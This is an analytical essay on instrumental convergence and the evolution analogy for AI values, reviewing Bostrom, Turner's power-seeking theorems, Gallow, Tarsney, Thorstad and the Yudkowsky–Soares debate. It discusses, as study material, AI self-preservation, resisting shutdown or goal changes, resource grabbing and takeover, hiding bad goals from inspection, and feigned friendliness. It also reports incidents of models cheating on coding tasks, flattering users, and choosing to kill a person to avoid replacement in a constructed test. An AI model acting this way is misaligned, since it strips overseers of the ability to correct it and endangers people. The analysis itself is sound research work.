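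In two papers in 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom, who took up the idea in 2012, thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. His version is that some instrumental goals would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

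### What almost any agent could use

An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own life. This reasoning fails for an agent that wants to be destroyed. A program that can copy itself may also have no reason to preserve a particular copy, as long as another pursues the same goal.

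For that reason, Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival. If an agent that wants paperclips lets somebody change its goal to staples, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to resist. It will still revise its instrumental goals as it learns. But Bostrom also describes reasons an agent might have to change its final goals. It might need others to trust it in a deal, so it adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets them verify the change. Other agents might reward it for having goals they like. It might already want to become compassionate. Or part of its utility function might take up so much memory and matter so rarely that the agent does better by deleting it.

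Self-improvement helps because an agent that reasons better makes better decisions. However, intelligence has drawbacks, and some agents have little use for more of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice might also gain little by becoming an expert. Bostrom expects the reason for self-improvement to be strongest when an agent's goals have almost no upper limit and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence. He makes a similar argument about better technology, but notes that what counts as better depends on whose goals it serves, so the Luddite weavers may have had good reasons to oppose mechanical looms.

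Resource acquisition helps because an agent with advanced technology could turn matter and energy into computers, backups, defences or almost anything else. Bostrom argues that even an agent without competitors might never stop acquiring resources, because it could colonise much of the universe by launching a single self-replicating space probe. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to defend it. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it had made 32. But this assumes that the agent gives up almost nothing to get the extra resources. An agent that can't gather resources easily, or whose rivals have already taken them, may do better with what it has. Bostrom also concedes that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates all of these arguments in ways that nobody fully understands.

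Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares instrumental goals to Aristotle's hypothetical necessity, where certain conditions must hold for someone to achieve a given end. Fourie adds that similar behaviour can arise by accident, when training, users and surroundings happen to combine to produce it. So a language model that resists being shut down, as some have in experiments, hasn't necessarily worked out that it needs to survive.

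### Why keeping options open often pays

Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of this reasoning into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a small example, an agent can either shut down permanently or go to a junction, where it can choose one of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. We don't know the rewards for the four end states (shutdown, A, B and C), so we treat them as random numbers drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes each equally likely to be the highest. Three of the four end states lie beyond the junction, so going there is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 end states beyond it, the probability would be 99%.

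The agent in this example usually avoids shutdown, even though it has no fear of death, because staying on lets it choose the best of three other outcomes, which is usually better by its goals than shutdown.

Turner and colleagues' result doesn't require the rewards to be independent. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 possible orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these orders and another end state gets it in 18, which is again 3/4 of the total. Thorstad explains that, in general, if every future available from state Y is also available from state X after the labels of some states are swapped, then X gives the agent more power than Y under at least as many shufflings of the rewards as the reverse. Given some further conditions about which states the agent can reach by other routes, moving to X is also optimal at least as often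 as moving to Y.

"Power" has an exact meaning here:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward that an agent starting in state s would collect if it always acted optimally. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula removes because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions we consider possible, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. If the rewards in the example are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5. The junction has a power of 0.75, the average value of the highest of three such rewards.

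The 3/4 figure depends on the four rewards being interchangeable, but developers train an agent to make it favour some outcomes over others. Suppose the rewards are again uniform between 0 and 1, but training adds a bonus b to some of them. If developers train the agent to stop when asked, the bonus might go to shutdown, which is then optimal with probability b + (1 − b⁴)/4. If they reward it for finishing tasks that require it to keep running, the bonus might go to A, B and C, and shutdown is then optimal with probability (1 − b)⁴/4.

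| Bonus b | Avoiding shutdown is optimal, if shutdown gets the bonus | Avoiding shutdown is optimal, if A, B and C get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 98% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The theorem therefore gives no probability that a trained agent will resist shutdown, unless training was about as likely to produce any shuffled version of the agent's rewards as the version it has. Thorstad makes this point with an agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2. This agent will shut itself down because it values shutdown most, even though most shuffled versions of it would avoid shutdown. He suggests that the theorem's defenders may mean that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have produced a shuffled version. That claim would need evidence, since it is hard to see why a small change in training would swap the value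 of shutdown with that of some arbitrary other state.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and there are three end states outside it, the highest of 1,003 interchangeable rewards lies in Dreamland 99.7% of the time. This seems to imply that anyone could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But a sensible agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, and if states can be near-duplicates, we can't infer much from the number of states. In the original example, the 3/4 falls to 1/2 if the agent values A, B and C exactly alike.

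A defender could reply that an agent's real-world options differ from one another far more than ways of counting sheep do. This seems right to me only as a claim about what agents are likely to care about, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to hold without any such claim.

 Gallow tests what happens when we try to do without any such claim.

### A superintelligence with random desires

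Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are unknown. Her utility function gives a number to each possible world (a complete way things could go), and Gallow treats these numbers as random. He assumes that no world has a higher expected value than any other, that values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it, and that learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes another. He then asks which acts her desires would make rational.

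In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia, a mind whose goals are unknown, is equally likely to choose either, even if one of them is to seize resources. Sia might, for example, want to calculate digits of pi and prefer not to stop to acquire resources. When there are three or more acts, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases in what Sia chooses.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act is an average of D over the worlds it might lead to, and averages vary less than single values. If D has a standard deviation of σ for each world, then the expected utility of an act with one certain result also has a standard deviation of σ, while that of an act with four equally likely results has a standard deviation of σ/2. Because its expected utility varies more, the certain act is more often the best option and more often the worst,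 and Sia always picks the best. This result assumes that the values are normally distributed. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that differ in how much they leave to chance have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. If anything, this makes Sia less likely to choose self-improvement, because she can't foresee what she will choose once she is smarter.

Sia is also more likely to choose acts that lead to further choices. Suppose that each day she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and their values are independent, the first is the best only a tenth of the time, so she waits with probability 90%. Gallow shows that this bias need not favour survival. If Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives, the bias favours playing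 roulette.

Finally, she tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. She can end up in one of three worlds, and she can reach two of them only by keeping her desires. If the values she assigns to these worlds are independent and have the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow considers this tendency the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

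He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

Critics reply that Gallow's model leaves out the actions in dispute. Acquiring resources is a first step that many plans share, not a complete plan for the rest of history. Suppose Sia has ten complete plans, and nine of them begin with building a better tool, each for a different purpose. If all ten plans are equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that she will start by building the tool, even if Gallow is right that she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

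This reply is mathematically correct, and it uses the same mechanism as the bias towards further choices that Gallow himself identifies. It doesn't show that resources always help, because plans that involve new technology may also leave more to chance, which makes each less likely to be the best. Gallow spreads probabilities over Sia's desires but not over the decisions she might face, so his results can't settle which effect is larger in practice. In most known environments, an agent with more energy and better tools can bring about many more outcomes, which favours the critics.

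His assumption that Sia's attitudes to different worlds are independent is also hard to accept. An agent that loves a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one. If an agent values similar worlds similarly, resources that help it move the world in one direction can be useful across a huge number of worlds. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about objectives had a similar weakness.

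### When we can rank options by power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops the independence assumption. Its agents have random utility functions, subject to three conditions: any shuffling of the utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about.

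If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it expands the range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, a random agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits the first pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can always ignore it.

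Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. Option X lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option Y lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth, while an agent that is hard to please assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest.

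| Expected utility | X: rule out one outcome | Y: favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent a disaster, and the other wants the power to hit a target. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of random agents. So even when we use power to predict which option an agent will probably take, we sometimes need to know something about its origin, the process that produced its utility function.

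Absolute power is an important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore more informative about an agent with a good chance of controlling everything than about one with many strong rivals. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for absolute power, and they may have to give up a quiet, private life to pursue power.

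### Useful things that aren't worth pursuing

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will probably pursue power, and that they will probably pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he isn't likely to try to become one.

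The first claim can be true while the others are false, as a numerical example shows. Suppose that taking over the world would give an agent a utility of 0.99, and that a failed attempt would leave it with 0. If it succeeds half the time, the expected utility of trying is about 0.5. Power would be useful both to an agent whose present prospects are worth 0.1 and to one whose prospects are worth 0.9, but only the first should try to take over.

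Some people expect a superintelligence to try anyway because trying would have so few downsides for it. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this argument assumes something about its desires. He is right about downsides, but the chance of success doesn't depend on desires in the same way. If greater ability raises that chance from 50% to 95%, the expected utility of trying rises to 0.94, and the contented agent should now try too. A forecaster who sees a weak agent leave power alone therefore learns little about what a stronger agent with the same goals would do. An agent that dislikes seizing power in itself is an exception. If it counts the seizure as a loss of 0.2, it won't try at either chance of success. Tarsney points out that such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power if we know nothing about an agent's preferences. Developers,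 however, can try to train an aversion into their systems.

Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' results support the wrong part of the case for catastrophe. They might help explain why people couldn't switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but they don't show that an agent would try to. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they present this as an extrapolation from their theorems. The theorems also concern agents that find the best policy available, and Heylighen doubts that any physical agent could do that for a realistic goal.

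In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin begins by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin concludes that if promotion means raising the probability of success, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. The comparison can't always be with doing nothing, though that is an obvious choice. If a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing, then doing nothing promotes his goal, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

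This changes what instrumental convergence implies. Whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but this needn't worry his neighbours unless those are his only options. Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but few agents will face that choice. Sharadin rejects the more dangerous claim that extreme resources serve almost any goal better than moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. He reaches a similar conclusion under a rival account, in which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes.

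The gum example works because the goal is small, easy and immediate. It works less well for Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips and has plenty of time. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent has miscounted, and each round of checks makes the remaining chance ten times smaller. The first round raises its probability of success by 0.0009, and the second by 0.00009. If it cares about nothing else, it has a reason to do both and to acquire whatever they require. If each round has a drawback that it considers as bad as losing 0.0001 in probability of success, it stops after one. Sharadin thinks that reasons of this kind are probably very weak, and he may well be right, but a weak reason is enough for an agent with no opposing reasons, and whether it has any depends on its final goals.

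### From indifference to harm

An agent that seeks resources will not necessarily harm people, so the argument needs a further step. Bostrom gives two reasons to expect harm from an agent that is indifferent to people. People are physical resources, and they might also be threats. In his example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would cooperate with people only until it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them.

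As an agent becomes more capable, one of the two reasons weakens and the other strengthens. People are obstacles to an agent if they can switch it off, retrain it or replace it with a rival. A more capable agent has less to fear from them, although they might still build another superintelligence. It could perhaps prevent that without killing anyone, by taking control of their computers. The resource argument becomes more serious as technology improves, because only an advanced agent could put most of the Earth to use.

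Neither reason follows from the desire for power alone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way. Gallow adds that a plan to exterminate humanity might leave a lot to chance, since people would respond unpredictably, and that a future without other agents might offer Sia fewer choices.

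An agent also doesn't need to care much about people in order to spare them. It only needs to value their survival, for its own sake, more than the fraction of its main goal it would give up by sparing them. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. If the agent could use all of the Sun's light and valued each unit equally, it would give up about half a billionth of its goal's value by leaving the Earth its share. For an agent that could use many stars, the fraction would be smaller still. A concern for human life too slight to affect the agent's everyday behaviour could therefore be enough to save everyone.

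This is a good answer to the simplest resource argument, but it may understate how much the agent would give up by sparing people. During a struggle for control, c includes the risk that people will win. If leaving them free raises the agent's chance of defeat by one percentage point, and the agent would lose everything if defeated, then c is 0.01, about 20 million times the loss from the sunlight alone. The agent might also lose a lot by delaying if the Earth is its only source of material for its first probes. A slight concern for people could therefore fail to protect them while the agent was taking over, even if it would be enough once the agent was secure.

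The concern would also have to be for the right thing. An agent that slightly values human life might satisfy itself with a small preserved population, or with simulated people who need less energy. It might also have other slight concerns that conflict with this one. Finally, w has to be above zero, and there is less reason to expect that of an alien AI than of one that has learned from human text.

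Trade could protect people even if w is zero. While people still control things that an AI wants, such as computers or its off switch, they could offer it resources in return for their safety. But the AI may have no reason to keep its side of the bargain once it no longer needs people. Bostrom's point about promises suggests that the AI could solve this by making it a final goal to keep the agreement and letting people verify that it has done so. Verification would require people to inspect the AI's goals, which Thorstad acknowledges may be difficult because advanced systems are hard to interpret and one with bad goals may have an incentive to hide them.

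An AI might also hesitate because it thinks it could be in a simulation. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might assign a significant probability to living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and that its instrumental reasons would then depend on the kind of simulation it thought it was in. It might spare weaker beings if it suspected that someone was testing how it treats them, but a different guess about the simulation's purpose might lead it to do the opposite.

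An agent that spared people's lives would not necessarily leave them in charge of anything. It could give up half a billionth of the Sun's light for their sake and still make every important decision itself. An agent that killed billions while taking over might also look after the survivors later. The arguments from slight concern and from trade bear mainly on whether anyone would survive, and much less on how many people would die in the takeover or how much freedom the survivors would have.

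## What does evolution show about how origins shape values?

We can infer little from instrumental convergence about what an agent wants for its own sake. To find out whether we can predict final goals from an origin, it helps to study a case where we know both. Natural selection is the only process that we know of that has produced general intelligence without learning from minds that already had it. Suppose an observer understood natural selection perfectly but had never met a human. How much could the observer have predicted about what people value?

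### Hits and misses

Bostrom thinks we shouldn't be very surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators, reproduction and protecting its offspring. If its species were social, it might also be loyal to its group, worry about its reputation and resent free-riders, who share the benefits of cooperation without contributing. This guess about aliens also describes people well.

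Some of these predictions need more information than others. Hunger and fear of injury follow from natural selection in almost any animal, since one that lacked both would soon die. Resentment of free-riders can be predicted only if the species cooperates. Care of offspring depends on how the species breeds, since many fish scatter their eggs and leave. Parents that care for their own young may still kill the young of others, as lions do.

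The failed predictions are at least as striking as the successful ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize them in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarizes their argument that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception, or that peacocks would like giant colourful tails. Some people also become monks or nuns and give up having children, or spend their savings on rescuing stray dogs. An observer who reasoned only from reproductive success would have thought all of these outcomes unlikely.

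In one of these examples, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who know that human taste evolved to favour sources of chemical energy. They predict that people will want bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt, and never think of ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* describes an informal test by someone who made the dish and found it better than expected. So the aliens would have been right that people could enjoy it, but wrong about what people would choose. A reader commenting on *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes to prove a point*, another posting of the same essay, adds that to predict chocolate ice cream the aliens would need to know about the chemistry of our biosphere, how mammals feed their young, how nervous systems work and much else. The reader suspects that this is far more than we know about any future superintelligence.

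It is easy to overrate evolution's successes in predicting human values because we already know what those values are. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* argues that parental love, romance, honour and even true altruism show the effects of natural selection among hunter-gatherers. That may be right, but anyone who explains honour this way already knew that people had it.

### Why we want things other than reproduction

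Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector" to explain how natural selection gives animals values. A vicarious selector is a mechanism inside an organism that rejects a bad action before it can do serious harm. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry. If it had no sense of taste, it might eat the poison and die, which is a slower form of selection. The bitter taste is a proxy for danger because the two usually occurred together in the lives of the animal's ancestors.

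Even bacteria have such mechanisms. A swimming bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. More complicated animals feel pain when a thorn scratches them, and some can imagine the pain when they see a thorn bush. People also have beliefs and social norms, which can make them avoid something that has never hurt them. Campbell pictured these mechanisms as a hierarchy in which newer, more abstract ones supplement the older ones. Heylighen stresses that the hierarchy never combines their outputs into a single score for reproductive success.

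An invented example shows why proxies are good enough for natural selection but fail later. One animal ranks foods by sweetness, and another by how much they will help it reproduce.

| Food | Sweetness | Value for reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter berry | 0 | −8 |
| Root | 2 | 3 |
| Ripe fruit | 6 | 6 |
| Drink with sucralose | 9 | 0 |

Before the drink exists, the two animals rank the foods in the same order and behave identically. Natural selection therefore can't favour either one for its choices, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them eat. Once the drink appears, the animal that likes sweetness switches to it, while the other still prefers fruit.

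*Thou Art Godshatter* describes a mind that values only reproduction. It would eat because it would know that starving animals don't reproduce, but it wouldn't invent condoms or cookies. Such a mind seems possible, but it would have to know what reproduction is and which actions lead to it. Our distant ancestors knew neither, though an animal doesn't need to know anything about genes to spit out a berry.

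Many people badly want children, which is close to what natural selection favoured. But *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that parents would still love their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes. Although loving one's children went together with spreading one's genes on the savanna, the two are separate, and the link between them may weaken further as technology improves.

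Proxies also help to explain why people care about other species. According to *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, friendship, romantic love and family love blurred together in humans into a general kindness. Kindness that broad can easily extend to a stray dog. Celibacy is harder to explain, but a vow of celibacy depends on beliefs and norms, which can overrule older desires. Some of the values that natural selection "failed" to align with reproduction are therefore among those people are proudest of. (We are hardly neutral judges, of course, since we use those same values to assess the result.)

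An observer who knew the proxies could have predicted human behaviour much better. If you know that people want sex for its own sake and often want few children, you can predict that they will buy contraceptives. An observer who failed to predict this would have mistaken the outcome natural selection favoured for the goal of the minds it produced.

### From evolution to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers risk making the same mistake. Soares summarizes the problem as "You don't get what you train for." On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he explained that a taste for sugary, fatty foods once led people to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. New technology turned a small difference between what people wanted and what was good for them into a large one. He expects something similar to happen with AIs that are helpful today.

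The argument is roughly that natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced minds that want other things. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in whatever direction would have improved its results. The network may likewise come to want things that merely accompanied good results in training. On this argument, when the AI becomes more powerful, it will have options it never had in training, and what it wants will diverge from what its developers wanted.

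Evolution supports the modest conclusion that training on an outcome need not produce a mind that wants that outcome. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, writing that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). Both claims can hold only if there is some reason to expect unpredictable preferences to be bad. That reason has to come from the counting argument and the fragility of human values. Human evolution can't provide it, because selection for reproductive success left humans with other values, including kindness.

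### Does training work like natural selection?

Pope, who co-wrote the attack on counting arguments, thinks that even the modest conclusion relies on a bad analogy. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) mainly argues against the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep it safe, but it also makes a separate point about values. Evolution shapes genes, which set up a brain and its reward signals, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. If the brain updates twice per second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Then the animal dies, most of what it learned disappears, and natural selection makes one slight change to the genes of the species. Gradient descent instead directly adjusts the network that will later act.

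Pope also regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs, because modern humans' brains learned from the modern world as they grew up. He therefore rejects the common description of humans as minds that evolution "trained" on the savanna and then "deployed" in cities. In his view, a difference in behaviour between the two groups doesn't show what happens when one trained mind meets a new situation.

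This is a good objection to a careless version of the analogy, but part of the analogy still holds. Babies like sweet things before they have learned much about food. Their reward signals took shape in one environment and now operate in another, much as a developer's reward might suit only the training tasks. But a developer can notice the problem and change the reward within weeks. In this respect, training is more like dog breeding than natural selection, because a breeder selects dogs for temperament and can correct mistakes in the next litter.

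Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, also emphasise that genes control the brain only coarsely. They think a better comparison for gradient descent is human learning, which changes the connections that produce behaviour. Someone raised in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree. Barnett and his co-authors therefore conclude that you do get what you train for.

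In the point-by-point response *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers that this fails for extramarital sex, which people have gone on having even though many cultures have condemned it. The two examples suggest that upbringing predicts which acts people will call wrong better than it predicts whether they will resist a strong temptation. But the temptation in S.K.'s example comes from an inherited drive. A neural network starts with random weights, so it has no inherited drives to compete with its training, although it might pick up competing motives at an earlier stage of training.

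Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ in this way, but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also in the book's supplement, they note that the human genome has only about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes of data. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A genome that small couldn't contain a complete guide to lying, but a few genes could make people look like good friends simply by making them good friends. A language model has much more room. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has about 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times the size of the genome. Gradient descent might therefore fill a model with a vast number of friendly conversational patterns without making it friendly.

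This reversal shows only that a network has enough capacity for pretence. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also has some bias towards simpler solutions, and they don't establish whether it is simpler for a network to care about people or to imitate caring convincingly. They also say that evolutionary biologists are still exploring guesses about how these traits arose. Their account of why people became honest is one such guess, so it is weak evidence.

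### Would friendly behaviour count against the argument?

Barnett and colleagues complain more generally that no observation of present AIs seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but without specific evidence we have no reason to believe in it.

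The comparison leaves out the role of origin. We trust the coworker partly because we know what people are usually like, and because nobody has spent months adjusting the coworker's brain to produce friendly behaviour. But Barnett and colleagues are right that friendly behaviour is relevant in principle. Suppose a friendly AI behaves well in 99% of conversations, while one that is only pretending does so in 95%. After 100 good conversations, the odds that the AI is friendly are about 62 times what they were before, if the conversations are independent. If the pretender also behaves well 99% of the time, the odds don't change. So the dispute is about how often a pretender would behave badly, and Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would be more testable if they specified that rate.

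They do list incidents that they think reveal alien drives, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks, the xAI chatbot Grok's antisemitic outbursts under the name "MechaHitler", and an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human vices, and that Hitler was human. S.K. offers a stranger case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o adopted a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, because making an AI with such drives safe might be no easier than preventing Germans from embracing Nazism. This seems right, since evidence that an AI will be human-like is not automatically evidence that it will be safe.

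### Could an AI be stranger than an alien?

Bostrom claims that an AI could be "far less human-like in its motivations than a space alien". The alien would have evolved, so it would probably have some of the motives common to evolved creatures, whereas an artificial mind need not have any of them. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, the old science fiction magazine covers on which bug-eyed monsters carry off women in torn dresses. The artists treated the women's attractiveness as a fact about the women and forgot that a monster with a different evolutionary history might not find them attractive. Someone who assumes that every AI wants to live makes a similar mistake.

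As a claim about what is possible, this is hard to deny. But Bostrom was writing in 2012, and a language model has something in common with us that his alien doesn't, since it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. An alien would share our evolutionary need to survive but not our books. To guess which of the two feels something like hunger, you should bet on the alien. To guess which one would agree with you about when it is acceptable to break a promise, you should probably bet on the language model. (What we could know about alien civilisations' values is a subject for a later section.)

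A more familiar mind is not necessarily safer. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish, aggressive creatures, although altruism can evolve under certain conditions. If that is right, what matters most about a superhuman computer is whether it evolved by natural selection, and people who fear that it will want to dominate us are projecting their own evolutionary history onto it.

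### Heylighen's case against the pessimists

Heylighen argues that living things have values because they must constantly rebuild themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A cell that stops taking in food and expelling waste will die, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A language model produces answers for other people rather than its own parts, and its goals come from their requests. If the power failed, it would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen therefore credits it with "acquired preferences" but no inherent drive to survive, compete or dominate.

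This is a good reason not to expect an evolved fear of death in a language model. But an agent doesn't need to fear death in order to have an instrumental reason to avoid it, since an unfinished task is enough. A model could also pick up a wish to survive from human writing, without having a metabolism. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of incidents includes several models that chose to kill a person for the sake of self-preservation, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed. (The next section examines what experiments on trained systems can establish.)

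Heylighen also argues that people select AI for its usefulness, which makes it submissive and eager to please. He recognises that this can do harm, saying that chatbots have encouraged some users in delusions and even suicide. This looks much like the problem with proxies he describes in animals. Users' approval usually accompanies real help, but developers who reward approval can get flattery instead. Heylighen calls reinforcement learning a form of vicarious selection, which makes it harder for him to treat AI training as free of evolution's difficulties.

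To illustrate how language models absorb human values from text, he gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is ...". It will probably continue with something like "morally wrong", and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport". The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds that you don't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. By the same reasoning, a model could predict what a kind person would say without being kind.

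However, someone who predicts what drunks will say also has a sober life, and it isn't clear that a language model has anything comparable. If it acts only by continuing text, then a reliable tendency to continue text kindly is a tendency to act kindly. The rival accounts of personas disagree about whether there is some other agent behind the text, and a sentence about killing innocent people isn't enough to settle that disagreement.

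Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis mainly because of the frame problem, the impossibility of checking every option. An intelligent agent needs something to direct its attention to what matters, and he thinks values do this. People notice dangers and opportunities long before they work out every consequence, and language models have learned similar habits from human text. He concludes that knowledge and values can't be separated in people or in language models.

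The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but not that it has to care about people. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov had a single goal and didn't examine every possible game. Heylighen could reply that shortcuts that work in chess don't work in the wider world, and he does say that such methods depend heavily on the problem. But an agent can know what matters to people without caring about them, as a skilled fraudster does when he uses that knowledge against them.

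Heylighen also uses the frame problem against instrumental convergence. An AI that tried to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and every human being, find a way to deal with each, and check how its solutions interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to avoid termites would make rust a bigger problem. No computer could finish this task, and he considers scenarios that depend on it "astronomically implausible".

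But an agent doesn't have to eliminate every obstacle to remove a few important ones. Heylighen mentions would-be Roman emperors who used coups and poisonings, and they couldn't compute the best possible plan either. Computational limits are a good reason to doubt that any agent will achieve absolute power or plan perfectly, but they don't show that seeking more power is useless. An agent's human opponents also have these limits. Heylighen's claim that a language model would never suggest making paperclips out of human flesh is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a harmful plan can consist of steps that look ordinary.

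Heylighen makes an exception to his optimism. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, natural selection would favour those that made the most copies, whether or not they were useful to people. They might then compete with us for electricity. The reasoning that leads him to expect today's language models to be harmless would lead him to expect these agents to be dangerous. He and Bostrom therefore agree more than they first appear to, since both would predict selfish motives in a mind that had evolved to survive.

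### How much one history can establish

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist says he keeps citing evolution because it is our only example of an optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. Pope thinks this doesn't justify the comparison. He imagines a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers should learn nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode. He argues that, similarly, once we know why evolution produced minds that don't care about genetic fitness, and know that AI developers don't do the same thing, we should stop citing it.

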